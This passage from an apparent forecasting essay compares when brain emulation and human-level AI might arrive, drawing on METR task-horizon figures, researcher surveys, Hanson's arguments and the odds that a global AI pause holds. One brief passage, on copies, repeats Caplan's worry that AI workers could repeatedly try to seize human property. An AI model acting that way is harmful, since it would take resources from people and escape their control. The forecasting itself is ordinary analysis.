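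Speed is another problem. The largest simulation so far had 86 billion simplified neurons and used 14,000 chips, but it ran at 1/120 of human speed. Its builders also had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan. The memo estimates that current chips and the connections between them might reach five times human speed. Going much faster is difficult because thousands of chips have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time.

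Hanson's typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, so an era of two calendar years would give its inhabitants two millennia of experience. At five times human speed, they would get only ten years. The arguments that emulated researchers could end the era within weeks would also be much weaker, because those researchers would have to rely on large numbers instead of fast thinking.

### How near is other AI?

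*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review drafted largely by AI models and checked by people. It suggests two signs that would undermine forecasts of slow AI progress: AI completing several-week software projects without human help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate are relevant to the first sign. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes of skilled human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the figure doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 120 hours, or three working weeks, in about a year. But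 METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a 50 per cent success rate would be too low for most jobs.

The best recent figure for the second sign comes from the AI company Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure is good evidence of rapid change within one company, but weaker evidence that AI is a quarter of the way to replacing researchers.

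Forecasts of when AI will match people vary widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. In the same survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. The table compares these dates with those for emulation.

| Milestone | Basis of the forecast | Date |
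|---|---|---|
| AI that can do most valuable work | Prediction markets and computing trends | 2030s |
| Machines that outperform humans at every task | Survey of AI researchers | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Same survey | 2116 |
| First human-scale emulation | Schons's optimistic estimate | Late 2040s |
| First human-scale emulation | The same, delayed by 20 to 50 years | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

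In the top row, AI arrives about a decade or more before emulation. The 2047 date is roughly the same as the most optimistic date for emulation, and if the 2116 date is right, emulations come first. It's hard to see why employers would wait 69 years to use machines that outperform people at everything, so the two survey answers can't easily both be right. AI researchers know more about what machines can do than about labour markets, which is a reason to give more weight to the earlier date.

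A newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), also gives a fairly late date for human-level AI. The median among experts is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Even that date would leave little or no time for an emulation era unless emulation arrived almost as early as Schons hopes.

### Hanson's case and the replies

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gives a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI and is "pretty sure" it won't arrive within thirty years. He thinks emulation is slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. He wrote this when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news.

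His caution comes partly from experience. He left physics for AI in 1983 because impressive demonstrations had persuaded him that machines must be close to human ability. He was wrong, and he says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He based his estimate of two to four centuries for AI on asking experienced researchers how far their fields had advanced towards human ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way.

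In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that most innovation consists of many small steps, so a field only halfway to its goal is unlikely to cover the rest in one jump. He regarded AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, as a large step but in line with earlier surprises in computing. He also noted that researchers predicted much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do almost everything, and he took this as a reason to distrust their shorter forecasts.

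On Slate Star Codex in 2016, Alexander objected that Hanson preferred informal conversations to large surveys of AI researchers, yet hadn't asked any neuroscientists when emulation would be ready. Hanson had cited research on crop yields and government spending to argue that more funding wouldn't speed up AI much, but Alexander thought this research provided little evidence about private investment in AI. Alexander also argued that engineers usually build a new technology before they understand its biological counterpart. For example, cars don't run on artificial muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings.

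Chace called Hanson's view of AI dogmatic. Hanson replied that believing emulation was more likely to come first was no more dogmatic than believing the opposite. This fairly answers the charge of dogmatism, but it isn't evidence that emulation will come first.

Hanson's case has weakened considerably since 2016, mainly because AI has advanced much faster than 5 to 10 per cent in twenty years. His point about small steps has held up better, since METR's measurements show fairly steady progress. But that progress has also been fast, with the length of task AI can complete growing more than 250-fold in about three years.

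Hanson's preferred warning sign is the share of income spent on AI, which he said had long been tiny and was rising very slowly. This sign might come too late to be much use. If the share started at 0.1 per cent and tripled every year, it would pass half within six years, and AI would look like a minor part of the economy for most of that time.

His estimate for emulation has held up better. In 2016 he expected it within roughly a century, and Schons's dates fall within that period even with the longest delay. Alexander was right that copying a brain is extremely hard, but slow progress on worms and flies doesn't contradict a forecast of a century. For emulations to come first, AI progress would probably have to slow for at least two decades, or governments would have to hold it back. Either could happen, but emulations now seem much less likely to come first than other AI.

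### If AI helps to build emulations

AI is already making emulation easier. Google's PATHFINDER software traces neurons and cuts the human work of proofreading about 80-fold. If AI became very good at jobs like this but remained poor at most others, it could help emulation arrive first. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process nearly as much, because researchers still have to prepare and image physical tissue, and a delay at one stage holds up those that follow.

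An AI able to do most jobs would help more, but too late to create an emulation era, because AI would already be doing most work by the time the first emulation was running. The memo estimates that emulation would take about six months after such an AI arrived if everything went right, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature, and scanning a human brain in a year would need around 16,000 microscopes.

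### If governments pause AI

A worldwide pause on AI could give emulation time to catch up. The memo assumes that a pause has the same chance of collapsing in every month. The chance that it lasts long enough is then:

e^(−years needed ÷ average length of pause)

How long a pause in AI development would have to last for emulation to come first depends on when the pause begins. If governments waited to pause until AI could do most research, and still let it help with emulation, one year might be enough. If they paused AI now, emulation might need at least twenty years on Schons's optimistic schedule.

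| Average length of pause | Chance it lasts 1 year | Chance it lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37 per cent | Almost zero |
| 5 years | 82 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 20 years | 95 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 100 years | 99 per cent | 82 per cent |

The pause would also have to keep AI out of most jobs. If governments stopped further research but let companies use AI that could already do human work, there would still be no emulation era. The memo gives a rough guess of 1 per cent for the chance that the world both agrees on a pause and finds emulations useful for safety.

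If an AI pause did last until emulations were cheap, the era could be much longer than Hanson's year or two. If the risk of collapse is constant and the pause lasts 20 years on average, its expected remaining length is always 20 years, however long it has already lasted. That risk might rise once emulated researchers could work in hidden laboratories. Even so, as of 2026, a lasting pause is the most plausible route to a long emulation era.

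### Living among more capable AI

Eon's stated aim is "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence". In such a world, emulations would exist but wouldn't do most of the work. The memo estimates that the chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and that AI built for a task would usually do it better than an emulation would.

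A biological human might keep some work even if AI were better at everything, because nobody can use a human brain to run AI. But an emulation needs computers that could run AI instead, so it would have to earn at least as much as the AI that could replace it. Emulations might still find work where customers or laws insisted on a human mind. Others could live on savings, as Hanson expects retired emulations to do. The memo suggests that people might also want copies of trusted individuals to oversee AI, but it concludes that biological humans with good AI tools could do this far more cheaply.

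### Which arguments also apply to AI workers?

The arguments about economic growth assume that factories can make workers, but not that those workers are human. Hanson makes this point too, and expects the economy to double every few months or faster once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as people. The formulas for reinvestment, construction delays and energy limits therefore apply to AI workers as well. The forecast from economic history would give their era a year or two, with the same weaknesses it has for emulations.

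The arguments about copies also partly apply to AI. Shulman's method of testing one copy and then running many might be even easier with AI, because it would depend less on finding people willing to accept deletion. Caplan's worry about repeated chances to seize human property also applies, perhaps more strongly, because AI workers would have no shared human past and no human friends from before they were copied.

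Other arguments depend on the workers having human minds. Hanson expects the emulation era to last partly because brains are hard to redesign. AI developers can retrain a system or replace it with a new design, so each generation of AI workers could last much less time than a generation of emulations. But AI might lack some human physical skills for years, so it would take over human jobs more gradually.

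Fatigue, careers and the need for friends matter much less for AI than for emulations. There is also no obvious way to convert an AI's running time into years of human experience, so Hanson's millennia of subjective time have no clear equivalent in an economy of AI workers. Such an economy also could not end because its workers had left the human range of abilities or motives, as they would never have been within it.
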